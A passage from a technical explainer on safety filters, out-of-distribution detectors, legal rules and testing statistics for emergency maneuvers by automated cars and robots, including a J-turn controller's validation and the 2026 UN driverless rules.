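| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

Compared with training without a backup, the best backup controller cut falls by about three quarters, while the two weaker ones roughly tripled them.

This is surprising, because even the 58% backup was much better than doing nothing in the test situations. But during training, the robots used it repeatedly and never learned to walk. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a similar cycle in a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable backup, where the robot keeps entering unsafe states, the backup keeps failing, and the robot never learns to avoid those states by itself. A backup's success rate in a single rescue therefore doesn't show how it will affect the whole system.

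How early the backup takes over also matters. With the 97% backup, training produced 9,634 falls when the backup intervened early, 17,722 with a looser limit and 29,984 with an even looser one. An earlier version measured danger poorly, and 61% of its falls occurred in runs where the backup never took over.

SafeExplorer is a method for learning from such mixed runs. It doesn't treat the backup's actions as if the policy had chosen them, and it trains the policy to imitate the backup only after a successful rescue. On three other simulated robots, it reduced training falls by factors of 21 to 255 compared with standard training. Including the falls that occurred while training the backups lowers those factors to between 2 and 21.

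A policy trained with a good backup can also come to depend on it. When the researchers switched off the 97% backup after training, the two-legged walker's reward fell from 636 to 260. A car whose policy depends on its safety filter would be dangerous whenever the filter failed, so engineers should test the policy with the filter off as well as on.

These results support testing a backup from the states in which it will take over. For a swerve, that means starting with the speed, road surface and remaining distance of a real emergency, after any delay in detecting it. The results come from simulated training, where a fall is harmless and the robot can start again, so they don't show that a weak backup would triple the crashes of a car that can already drive.

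### What the road rules allow

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It defines a collision risk as imminent when the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must then brake as hard as necessary, up to the car's full capability, and may also steer around the danger when appropriate. It must continue the emergency maneuver until the risk has passed or the driver has switched the system off.

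As adopted, the regulation didn't let the car cross a lane marking while steering around a danger. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side, so it could pass debris near the edge of the lane but not a truck blocking the lane. The limit is reasonable on a motorway, because the next lane may contain fast traffic that the sensors have missed. But it would rule out most of the swerves that prevented a collision in the T-junction simulations by Arab and colleagues. Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, but a planned lane change is a different maneuver from an emergency swerve.

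The regulation treats the minimal risk maneuver separately. When, for example, the driver ignores a request to take over, the car slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is too gentle for the truck.

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must use audited safety processes, credible tests and structured evidence to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor the vehicles in service and record data from them. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*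 (2026).

*UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, summarises the standard as at least as safe as a human and describes the demands on driving skill as modest. This approach relies more on the manufacturer's evidence than on a list of approved maneuvers. A manufacturer that wants its cars to swerve across a lane marking would presumably have to show that doing so reduces overall risk, including the risk to people in the other lane. National rules may be more specific. China plans mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for its automated cars, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

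Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles addresses some of these choices. A vehicle must avoid and reduce harm and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age. The law also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. A remote supervisor can then approve another maneuver. Waiting for approval is practical when passing a broken-down van, but not when avoiding a truck less than a second away.

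Britain's Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency. In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether designers should let automated cars mount the pavement to avoid a collision, make way for an emergency vehicle or keep traffic moving. Some respondents accepted the first two reasons, while others argued that pedestrians should be able to rely on the pavement being free of cars.

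A car letting an ambulance through can mount the kerb slowly and stop if someone appears, but a car avoiding a collision would reach the pavement at speed, with little time to check for people.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such a driver might well mount an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road, but not one full of people. An automated car could meet that standard only if it had checked the pavement for people before it needed to mount it.

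## Detecting that a proposed action is unfamiliar

A safety filter that simulates a swerve uses a model to predict how the car will respond. If the model's training data contain no similar swerve, the prediction may be little better than a guess, yet look as definite as any other. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag such predictions before the car acts on them.

Either the situation or the action can be unfamiliar on its own. An elephant in the road is an unfamiliar situation, but the right action, slowing down, is ordinary. A J-turn is an unfamiliar action even in an empty car park. The combination can also be new when both parts are familiar. For example, a car may have recorded thousands of icy roads and thousands of sharp turns but never a sharp turn on ice, so its model has little data for predicting the result.

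In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show why a detector has to consider the action as well as the scene. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, on images of a simulated car. The simulation had two obstacles, and the training data had no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict the result of driving into that obstacle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

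The predicted scene looked ordinary, so a detector that checks only predicted scenes would have little to flag. In a related test, a filter with such a detector recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Checking the action as well raised this to 87%, and the paper's method, which estimates how well the model can predict the action's result, reached 95%.

### How the detectors work

A detector can measure distance from the training data. A neural network converts each camera image into a long list of numbers, called features. Let μ be the average list in the training data and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new list f is:

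(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away, so its score is 9.

The distance can be large when nothing is wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) used this distance to detect failures by a robot policy. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag) was 67.0% on tasks it had seen and 51.3% on new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

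Another kind of detector uses an ensemble, several networks trained to predict the result of the same action. The networks start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to differ only where the training data don't determine the result. Their disagreement is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty, though an imperfect one, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

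Each network in Seo and colleagues' ensemble predicts a bell curve of possible results. Their measure, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, discounts the scatter that the networks already expect from chance. For two networks whose predictions differ by Δ and have the same standard deviation σ, it simplifies to:

u = −ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)))/2]

Suppose one network predicts that a swerve will move the car 1 m sideways and the other predicts 3 m. If σ is 0.5 m, u is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If σ is 2 m, the two predicted distributions largely overlap and u is only 0.12.

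Comparing successive plans can also reveal a problem. Many robot policies plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. A large mismatch between them suggests that the policy is unreliable in that situation. For example, a car might plan to pass the truck on the left and, a tenth of a second later, on the right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a detector of this kind, STAC, which compares the distribution of possible plans at one step with the distribution at the next.

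A change of plan can also be sensible, for instance when a gap opens. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the mismatch over time, giving 90% of the weight to the previous average at each update. If a constant mismatch suddenly appears, the average takes seven updates to reach half its value. At ten plans a second, that takes 0.7 of the 0.9 seconds that the car in the truck example has.

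### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, builds ensemble disagreement into a safety filter:

1. An ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the result of each action, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty u.
2. Using recordings held back from training, the researchers choose a threshold ε that familiar transitions (a state, an action and its result) seldom exceed.
3. The system treats any transition with u above ε as a failure, just like a collapse that the model predicts confidently.
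4. A reachability calculation finds the states from which the robot can avoid both kinds of failure. The filter overrides the policy if its action is too uncertain or would leave no safe way to continue.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that ranks past examples to bound how often new ones will exceed a limit. For a robot that plays Jenga, the researchers held back 30 recordings. In each, they found the level of uncertainty that 90% of the steps stayed below. They set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 levels, because 0.9 × (30 + 1) rounds up to 28. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will stay below the threshold.

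This limits false alarms only on familiar data, and the limit is loose. At ten checks a second, it would allow an average of one false alarm per second. The method doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar transitions, because the researchers have no representative sample of them.

In the Jenga test, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a tower and put it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe, 8% of the replays failed, compared with 82% for a similar filter that ignored uncertainty, even though that filter had a larger safety margin. But every replay began with a plan known to fail, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good plan.

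A simulated task gives a better idea of that cost. A robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. In 1,000 trials for each version, the results were:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
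| UNISafe with a measure that doesn't separate out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. The last version had slightly fewer failures, mainly because it often did not finish.

Seo and colleagues also tried subtracting uncertainty from the reward during training, as some pessimistic methods do. The resulting policy failed in 63% of trials. Adding UNISafe cut the failure rate to 26%, but the robot then ran out of time in 33% of trials.

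More data can make the detector unnecessary. In tests with a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, the training data included 1,000 expert drives and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, the filter's balanced accuracy at telling safe states from unsafe ones was 84% without the uncertainty term and 93% with it. With 500 random drives, it was 97% either way. The benefit also depended on where the car started. With 50 random drives, the uncertainty term raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82% in 181 difficult starts that pointed the car towards the obstacle. Across all safe starts, the share was 98% without the term and 97% with it.

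### Monitors for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that produces movements from camera images and an instruction in words. These models are meant to attempt tasks they weren't trained on. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unseen scenario as a failure is therefore too restrictive.

SAFE uses a small network, trained on successful and failed runs, to score how likely the current run is to fail. The network's input is the policy's last layer of features, which represent the situation and may also reflect the coming action, but SAFE does not predict what that action will do. Averaged over four sets of simulated tests, a failed run on a new task scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best distance-based method. SAFE also outperformed the other methods on data from a real robot, which included 30 successful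 and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

VLA-FAIL scores the situation using the Mahalanobis distance and the planned action using the mismatch between successive plans. It raises an alarm if either score is too high, needs no examples of failure and adds only 1–3 milliseconds to each decision. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two policies on six real tasks. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the mismatch alone separated failures from successes at least as well as the full system, but the distance usually gave an earlier warning. VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing, for example by ignoring its instructions.

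In *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), one network estimates risk from the current image. Another predicts the features of the scene that would follow the proposed actions, and the system scores those features for risk in the same way. Balanced accuracy ranged from 71% to 90% on three real tasks.

ReAP's predictions depend on the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues gave the predicting network actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy in one set of simulations fell from 76% to 67%. When they retrained the network with every action set to zero, its accuracy fell to 60%. The robot ignored the alarms in the real-world tests, so these show that ReAP can detect failures but not that it can prevent them. ReAP also learns from past failures, so it could give an unfamiliar maneuver a low risk score just because its training data contain no example of that maneuver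 going wrong.

### Thirty-six alarms an hour

If a car checks for danger ten times a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Many would come in clusters, because successive camera images are similar. Even if all of them came in clusters of six, the car would react to a nonexistent danger every ten minutes on average.

To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the car would need a false-alarm rate of one in 36 million checks. Conformal prediction can't guarantee this without about 36 million independent calibration examples, because the lowest rate it can guarantee with N examples is 1/(N + 1).

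SAFE's limit on false alarms applies to a whole run, however many checks it contains. With a limit of 5% and runs that last a minute, false alarms would interrupt at most three runs an hour on average. But the researchers calibrate the limit on tasks the detector has seen, so it may not hold for new ones.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. A false alarm every ten minutes may be tolerable if the agent only eases off the accelerator, but not if it swerves.

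Designers can instead limit missed hazards by using conformal prediction to calibrate the threshold on unsafe examples, but the filter then refuses more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures part of this effect by grouping similar situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the unsafe examples in a cell only by rejecting the safe ones too.

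Suppose a car's features don't distinguish wet roads from dry ones, so one cell holds both 60 successful swerves on dry roads and 5 failed ones on wet roads. A filter that accepts none of the failures must also reject the 60 successes. If the data contain 200 safe examples, it rejects at least 30% of them. In Mootz and colleagues' navigation tests, a separate network trained only to recognise safety distinguished safe from unsafe examples best, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. Even such a network can't recover information that the sensors didn't record.

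### When every option is unfamiliar

An emergency such as the truck 18 m ahead is unfamiliar, so a detector that scores the situation may raise an alarm whatever the car plans to do. A detector that scores transitions can have the same problem. Suppose it rejects any action with an uncertainty above 1, and the uncertainty is 1.2 for carrying on, 1.5 for braking and 2.2 for a swerve that would work. It rejects all three. If the car then takes the least unfamiliar action, it carries on and hits the truck at full speed.

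The alarms in this example are correct, because the model cannot predict the results well. But uncertainty about an action is different from the harm the action would do, so the alarms are not a good reason for the car to choose one action over another.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, found a similar gap between recognising danger and choosing an action. In simulations of robot arms handling household objects, the policy proposed 16 movements at each step. Several networks learned to predict which movements would break a safety limit, for example by pushing another object more than 5 mm. The best network gave a dangerous case a higher risk score than a safe one 86% of the time. But a network given no information about the proposed movement did just as well, so the score mostly measured how dangerous the situation was. Among movements proposed in the same situation, the networks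 gave a dangerous one a higher risk score than a safe one only 55–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The networks had little chance to learn this distinction because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations included both safe and unsafe movements. A car would have the same difficulty if its training data contained few emergencies in which one maneuver worked and another didn't.

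In about 43% of the situations where the policy's first choice was unsafe, Bolla found no safe movement among 64 candidates.

### Falling back to a safer action

The usual response to an alarm is to fall back to a standard action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a sequence of fallbacks for a robot with no acceptable action. The robot first tries to stop safely, then backs up to an earlier position, searches for a new plan and finally asks a person to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides, because a robot that constantly stops can be safe but useless.

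One version of UNISafe halts and asks for help if even the backup action is too uncertain. Halting is sensible for a robot that plays Jenga. Most of the tests described here involve arms that slowly handle blocks, cups or cloth, and such an arm can usually hold still until someone arrives. But if the car tries to stop, it hits the truck. The tests also allow more time than the car has. In ReAP's simulations, the first alarm came on average about 40% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

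Falling back could help the car more if it happened before the emergency. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as confidence falls. If the car had slowed from 72 to 50 km/h because the junction was unfamiliar, it could have stopped in about 10 m, well short of the truck, assuming excellent grip and no delay in braking. However, the car would also slow down at harmless places that look unusual.

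Other filters adjust to the model's errors as they appear. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates the size of these errors during operation and plans for the worst result consistent with that estimate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses prediction errors to adjust the threshold for intervening. Both approaches suit gradual changes, such as a road that becomes slippery over several minutes. If a truck appears 0.9 seconds before impact, the car has few errors to learn from.

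An agent can also design a fallback on the spot. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large AI models to help generate fallbacks for mobile robots and accepts a new one if it stays away from known failures. Such a fallback may suit the scene better than stopping, but it may itself be a novel maneuver.

### Ranking harm and uncertainty together

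The car could instead compare all its options, including the uncertain ones. Let m be an action's predicted loss, w the probability that the prediction is badly wrong, and L the loss if it is. The expected loss is:

(1 − w)m + wL

Suppose the truck is certainly real and braking has a loss of 100. The swerve has a predicted loss of 30, but there is a probability w that the prediction is wrong, in which case the loss is 150 because the car may hit someone else. The swerve is better as long as w is below about 58%. At w = 40%, its expected loss is 78. A filter that rejects every action with w above 20% would make the car brake, for a loss of 100.

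*SEVI* (2026) checks risk and uncertainty against separate thresholds and switches to a recovery policy if either is too high. The recovery policy's training objective uses only predicted risk, so the policy could favour an unfamiliar action whose risk the system has underestimated.

Ranking depends on accurate values of m and w. Engineers can convert ensemble disagreement into a probability only by checking many predictions against real results. In Bolla's experiments, choosing among the candidates and two fallback movements raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks when an exact copy of the simulation predicted each result. On one benchmark, a typical error of about 3 mm in object positions eliminated 70% of that gain, so the predictions may need to be very accurate. The exact predictions also took 5–8 seconds when the first choice was unsafe,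 far too long for a car.

### Exempting tested maneuvers

Engineers can avoid much of this ranking by preparing a few maneuvers in advance. Bolla's two fallbacks were to lift the arm, or to lift it while moving away from the nearest object. When the robot tried only these after an unsafe first choice, its safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full system's on one benchmark and within 3.5 on another. The robot still needed exact predictions to decide when to use the fallbacks.

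A car's designer could exempt a well-tested swerve from the usual check for unfamiliar actions, however rare the swerve is in driving logs. This seems the best of the three responses in the truck case, because the car doesn't have to treat the swerve as unknown or rely on an unchecked prediction.

The exemption should cover only the tested conditions. If engineers tested the swerve at 50–80 km/h on dry roads, the car could use it at 72 km/h on a dry road but not on ice. The detector would compare the car's speed, grip and available space with the tested range, instead of checking whether drivers often swerve. Grip is the hardest of these to check, because a car may not be able to measure how slippery the road is until it brakes or turns hard.

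## Testing a maneuver that is almost never used

A car can rely on a rarely used maneuver only if engineers have tested it in conditions like those of a real emergency. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) examines a controller with a reported success rate of 90.11%. Only 195 of 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions (16.9%) met the paper's standard.

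### The J-turn and its controller

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards, still travelling in the same direction. The maneuver has five phases: accelerating in reverse, steering hard, counter-steering to stop the spin, accelerating forwards and braking. The car has to be reversing first, so a J-turn would not help with a truck 18 m ahead. But it could get a car away from a danger in front of it when there is no room for an ordinary turn.

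The controller, G-Maneuver, sets a fixed command for each phase and the conditions for switching to the next. The result depends mainly on when it switches, because the car cannot undo a late switch. The two most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the angle at which it starts to counter-steer.

G-Maneuver comes from an earlier paper, *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025), in which language-model agents propose the commands, check them against safety limits, try them in the CARLA driving simulator and revise them after each run. If the car turns 12 degrees too far, for example, the next attempt might use gentler steering.

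Azdam and colleagues counted a run as successful if the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180. A sedan succeeded in 90.11% of runs and a sports coupe in 70.57%. The sedan's median error was 5.35 degrees, but in its worst run the car ended up facing almost exactly the way it had started.

All the runs used dry asphalt and the same starting state. The score that guided the revisions covered the final heading, collisions and jerkiness, so a car could score well while still sliding. Chandra Shekar and colleagues argue that validation should be independent of training. It should vary conditions that training held fixed and apply criteria that training did not reward.

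### The acceptance test

They accepted a trial only if it met two requirements:

- **Rotation:** the car turned 170–190 degrees while the J-turn controller was active.
- **Recovery:** during the last half-second before the controller handed over, the car rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and its sideslip angle stayed within 15 degrees.

The trials covered every combination of four types of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three counter-steering angles, both day and night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. The simulation contained no obstacles or other vehicles, so it tested only the execution of the maneuver.

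The car completed the rotation in 215 trials and had also settled in 195 of them. In 666 trials it turned too little, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and in 271 it turned too far. Success depended strongly on the switching points:

| Reverse speed when steering starts | Trials accepted |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 43.8% with counter-steering at 75°, none at 90° or 105° |
| 10 m/s | 37.5–56.2%, depending on the angle |
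| 14 m/s | 12.5% at 75°, none at 90° or 105° |
| 18 m/s | 2.1% at 75°, none at 90° or 105° |

Delaying the counter-steer helped at 10 m/s but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s. Engineers who varied one setting at a time could have missed that the effect of the delay depends on speed.

### A misleading score

The simulator's own test software used a looser score. It accepted any heading change within 25 degrees of a half turn, as long as it recorded no collision, and it counted rotation after the controller handed over.

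The looser score passed 156 trials and the stricter test passed 195, but only 80 trials passed both. The looser score also rejected 73 acceptable trials because resetting the scene had triggered collision signals.

Worse, it gave the highest rating, 54.2%, to steering at 18 m/s and counter-steering at 105 degrees, so an engineer who relied on this score would have chosen that setting. Under the stricter test, it never completed the maneuver under control. The car had typically turned only 158 degrees when the controller handed over, then coasted to 180.

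The car also spun faster in rejected trials, where its peak rate of rotation averaged 181 degrees per second, compared with 150 in accepted trials. The average was 198 when the car turned too far. A failed J-turn may therefore do more harm than just leaving the car in the wrong place.

### What the 16.9% measures

The 16.9% does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on the road. The grid gives equal weight to every combination, including switching points the controller was never tuned to use, and real emergencies would not be spread evenly across it.

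The simulator may also have caused some of the failures. The maneuver failed in all 288 trials that began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car isn't placed on the road just before an emergency, although it might have just hit a bump. Without those trials, the acceptance rate rises to 22.6% overall and from 56.2% to 75% for the best setting.

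The acceptance rate in fog was only 4.9%, but the car was already rolling slowly at the start of those trials, so the cause is unclear. With fog also excluded, the best setting succeeded in between 74% and 100% of the remaining trials. This is compatible with the original 90%, although choosing the best of 12 settings after seeing the results makes the controller look better than it is.

The tests were also less varied than the number of trials suggests. Whether it was day or night and how long the driving continued afterwards made almost no difference, so the grid is closer to 192 different conditions, each repeated six times.

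### The effect on the decision to act

The success rate changes how sure a car should be of the danger before it acts. Suppose that a successful maneuver does no harm, while a failed one has a loss of 100 in a real danger and 50 in a false alarm. Suppose also that conventional action has a loss of 100 in a real danger and none in a false alarm. If the maneuver succeeds with probability s in either case, the expected losses are M = 100(1 − s) and F = 50(1 − s). The decision rule from the first part then requires:

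p > 50(1 − s) / [50(1 − s) + 100s]

| Success rate used | Required probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 90%, under the development conditions | 5% |
| 75%, best setting without the half-second starts | 14% |
| 56%, best setting | 28% |
| 17%, whole grid | 71% |

Suppose the danger is 30% likely. A car that assumes the maneuver succeeds 90% of the time expects a loss of 6.5 from the maneuver and 30 from conventional action, so it chooses the maneuver. If the true success rate is 17%, the maneuver's expected loss is 54, and the car has chosen wrong even if its estimate of the danger is perfect.

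These losses are illustrative, and a J-turn is not a substitute for braking in most emergencies. But the same calculation applies to a swerve, and it shows why relying on a success rate measured only under the training conditions can be dangerous.

### The gap between simulator and vehicle

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then tried the maneuver on a real Mini Cooper S with a robot operating the steering. The car performed two J-turns in an open car park, reaching about 6 m/s, and turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Both turns were within the 10-degree tolerance, though the second only barely, and the car stayed stable.

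The simulated forces were much less realistic. Under the development conditions, simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Even in the accepted trials, the peak averaged 17 m/s², nearly twice the limit for a friction coefficient of 0.9. Yet the simulated car's body leaned only about 0.25 degrees, compared with 2.63 and 1.94 degrees for the real one. Harder cornering should make a car lean more, so the researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

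This error also casts doubt on the 16.9%, because the spin depends on the forces at the tyres. A more realistic simulator might give a higher or lower figure. In rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the acceptance rate was 22.6%, slightly better than the 20.1% on dry roads. It's hard to know whether a real car would show the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that measures of the car's movement carry over from simulation to the real vehicle better than measures of force. Their evidence is limited. For example, peak sideslip was 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 degrees in simulation, but they calculated the real angle from the car's heading by assuming that its direction of travel stayed nearly constant. Under that assumption, the calculated sideslip passes through 90 degrees in any half turn, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

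The two real runs also differed greatly from each other, with peak rotation rates of 40 and 128 degrees per second. More real runs are needed to show what is normal for this car.

### How many successful trials are enough

If a maneuver has a failure rate f and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on f with 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small medical trials, the limit is:

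f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger numbers of trials, this is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The two real J-turns therefore show that the maneuver is possible, but they provide almost no evidence of how reliable it is. The F-16's ground-collision system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing, which is much stronger evidence about its reliability.

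With the losses used above, 15 successful trials would be enough to show that the required probability of danger is no higher than about 10%, but only for conditions like those in the trials. Fifteen successful swerves on one dry track are weak evidence that the maneuver will work on a wet road. Running 15 trials for each of the 16 combinations of weather and waiting time in the J-turn study would take 240 trials. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1% in each combination would take almost 4,800, even if none failed.

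One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the plausible failure rate to about 1.6%. If the engineers then change the controller to fix the problem, they can't simply count the earlier successes as evidence for the new version.

### Why road miles are not enough

Driving on public roads produces very few trials of an emergency maneuver. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

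Some fleets now cover distances on this scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence about Waymo's overall driving, but a car that avoids most emergencies can have an excellent record even if it swerves poorly in an emergency.

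Suppose a car needs a particular swerve once every 10 million miles. It would use the swerve about 27 times in 271 million miles. Even if the swerve worked every time, its true failure rate could still be above 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 3 billion miles, during which the software would probably change many times.

Road miles are much more useful for measuring false alarms, because the car can record when it would have swerved without actually swerving. Engineers can therefore measure the false alarm rate before they enable the maneuver. If the car records no needless activations in a million miles, the rate is probably below three per million miles.

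### Using simulation to save real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with fewer real ones. They repeat each real trial in the simulator, measure the average difference between the real and simulated results, and use it to correct the results of the larger set of simulated trials.

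Suppose a swerve succeeds in 95% of 2,000 simulated trials. Engineers repeat some of these trials on a track, where 75% succeed, compared with 90% of the same trials in simulation. The simulator overestimates success by 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The method also calculates an uncertainty range that remains valid with few trials.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20–25% when simulated and real results were moderately correlated, and not at all when they were uncorrelated. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a related method that lets engineers check the results after every trial without invalidating the limits, but demonstrates it only on synthetic examples.

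Using simulation to avoid even a few real trials helps when each one risks a car. But simulation cannot replace most real trials, and two real J-turns provide too little information to correct the simulator.

### From simulation to restricted use

It makes sense to start testing in simulation, where failures harm nobody. To reduce the number of trials, Chandra Shekar and colleagues first tested the extremes of each setting, then searched between successes and failures for the boundary. They also checked points in the middle of the grid and explored around every success. With 631 of the 1,152 trials, this method found 181 of the 195 successes, but it missed two small groups of successes surrounded by failures. It could also miss a small group of failures surrounded by successes, which would be more dangerous.

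*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger programme for emergencies that other road users cause. Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios and compared its car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. The model evaluated braking, swerving left and swerving right, and used whichever gave the best result. Waymo's car had to do at least as well on collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, so good results in one group could not offset bad results in another.

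Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists that the car could hit safely. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. This check guards against a simulator that underestimates collisions, but tests with soft dummies don't measure how well it predicts a crash with a truck.

Even a large collection of scenarios has gaps. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added new ones. The programme also left out collisions with other road users after the car stopped or entered another lane. This is a serious omission for swerves, because one of their main risks is moving into someone else's path.

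Track tests of a drastic maneuver can begin at low speed, with plenty of space and nobody in the car's path. When Waymo records emergencies on a track, its staff first rehearse with only one road user moving at a time and mark lines that nobody may cross. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran their real J-turns under conditions where the simulator predicted the car could complete the turn. This is sensible for the first runs, but it can't show whether the simulator correctly predicts where the maneuver fails. Later trials have to approach the conditions where it predicts failure, with no people on board if possible.

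The global rules for driverless cars adopted in June 2026 also require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). Because the rules rely on the manufacturer's own evidence, a manufacturer would have to justify the number and variety of its swerve trials.

Engineers should limit the first public use to the speeds, road surfaces and amounts of free space that the track tests covered. Waymo expands its service in a similar way, starting with a small area and limited conditions and adding harder ones as evidence accumulates. Engineers could first allow an emergency swerve only on dry roads with an empty lane beside the car, and have the car brake in all other cases. They should review every use of the swerve, but extending it to wet roads would require new trials on wet surfaces, not just a few successful swerves on the road.

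## How pilots and drivers are trained for emergencies

Airlines, like the makers of automated cars, have to prepare for emergencies that rarely happen. A pilot may never need a particular emergency maneuver in an entire career, so airlines teach and test it almost entirely in simulators. Drivers practice emergency maneuvers much less, and some driver training appears to have made young men crash more often.

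### Procedures learned by heart

Some emergencies leave no time to look anything up. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at cruising altitude, its pilots may have less than a minute before lack of oxygen impairs their judgment. They therefore memorize the first steps, such as putting on their oxygen masks, and read the rest from a checklist.

Crews decide before takeoff how they will respond to an engine failure on the runway, so they don't have to weigh the risks of stopping and continuing at high speed. For each takeoff, they calculate a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, they stop. If it fails above V1, they take off on the remaining power, because they may not have enough runway left to stop.

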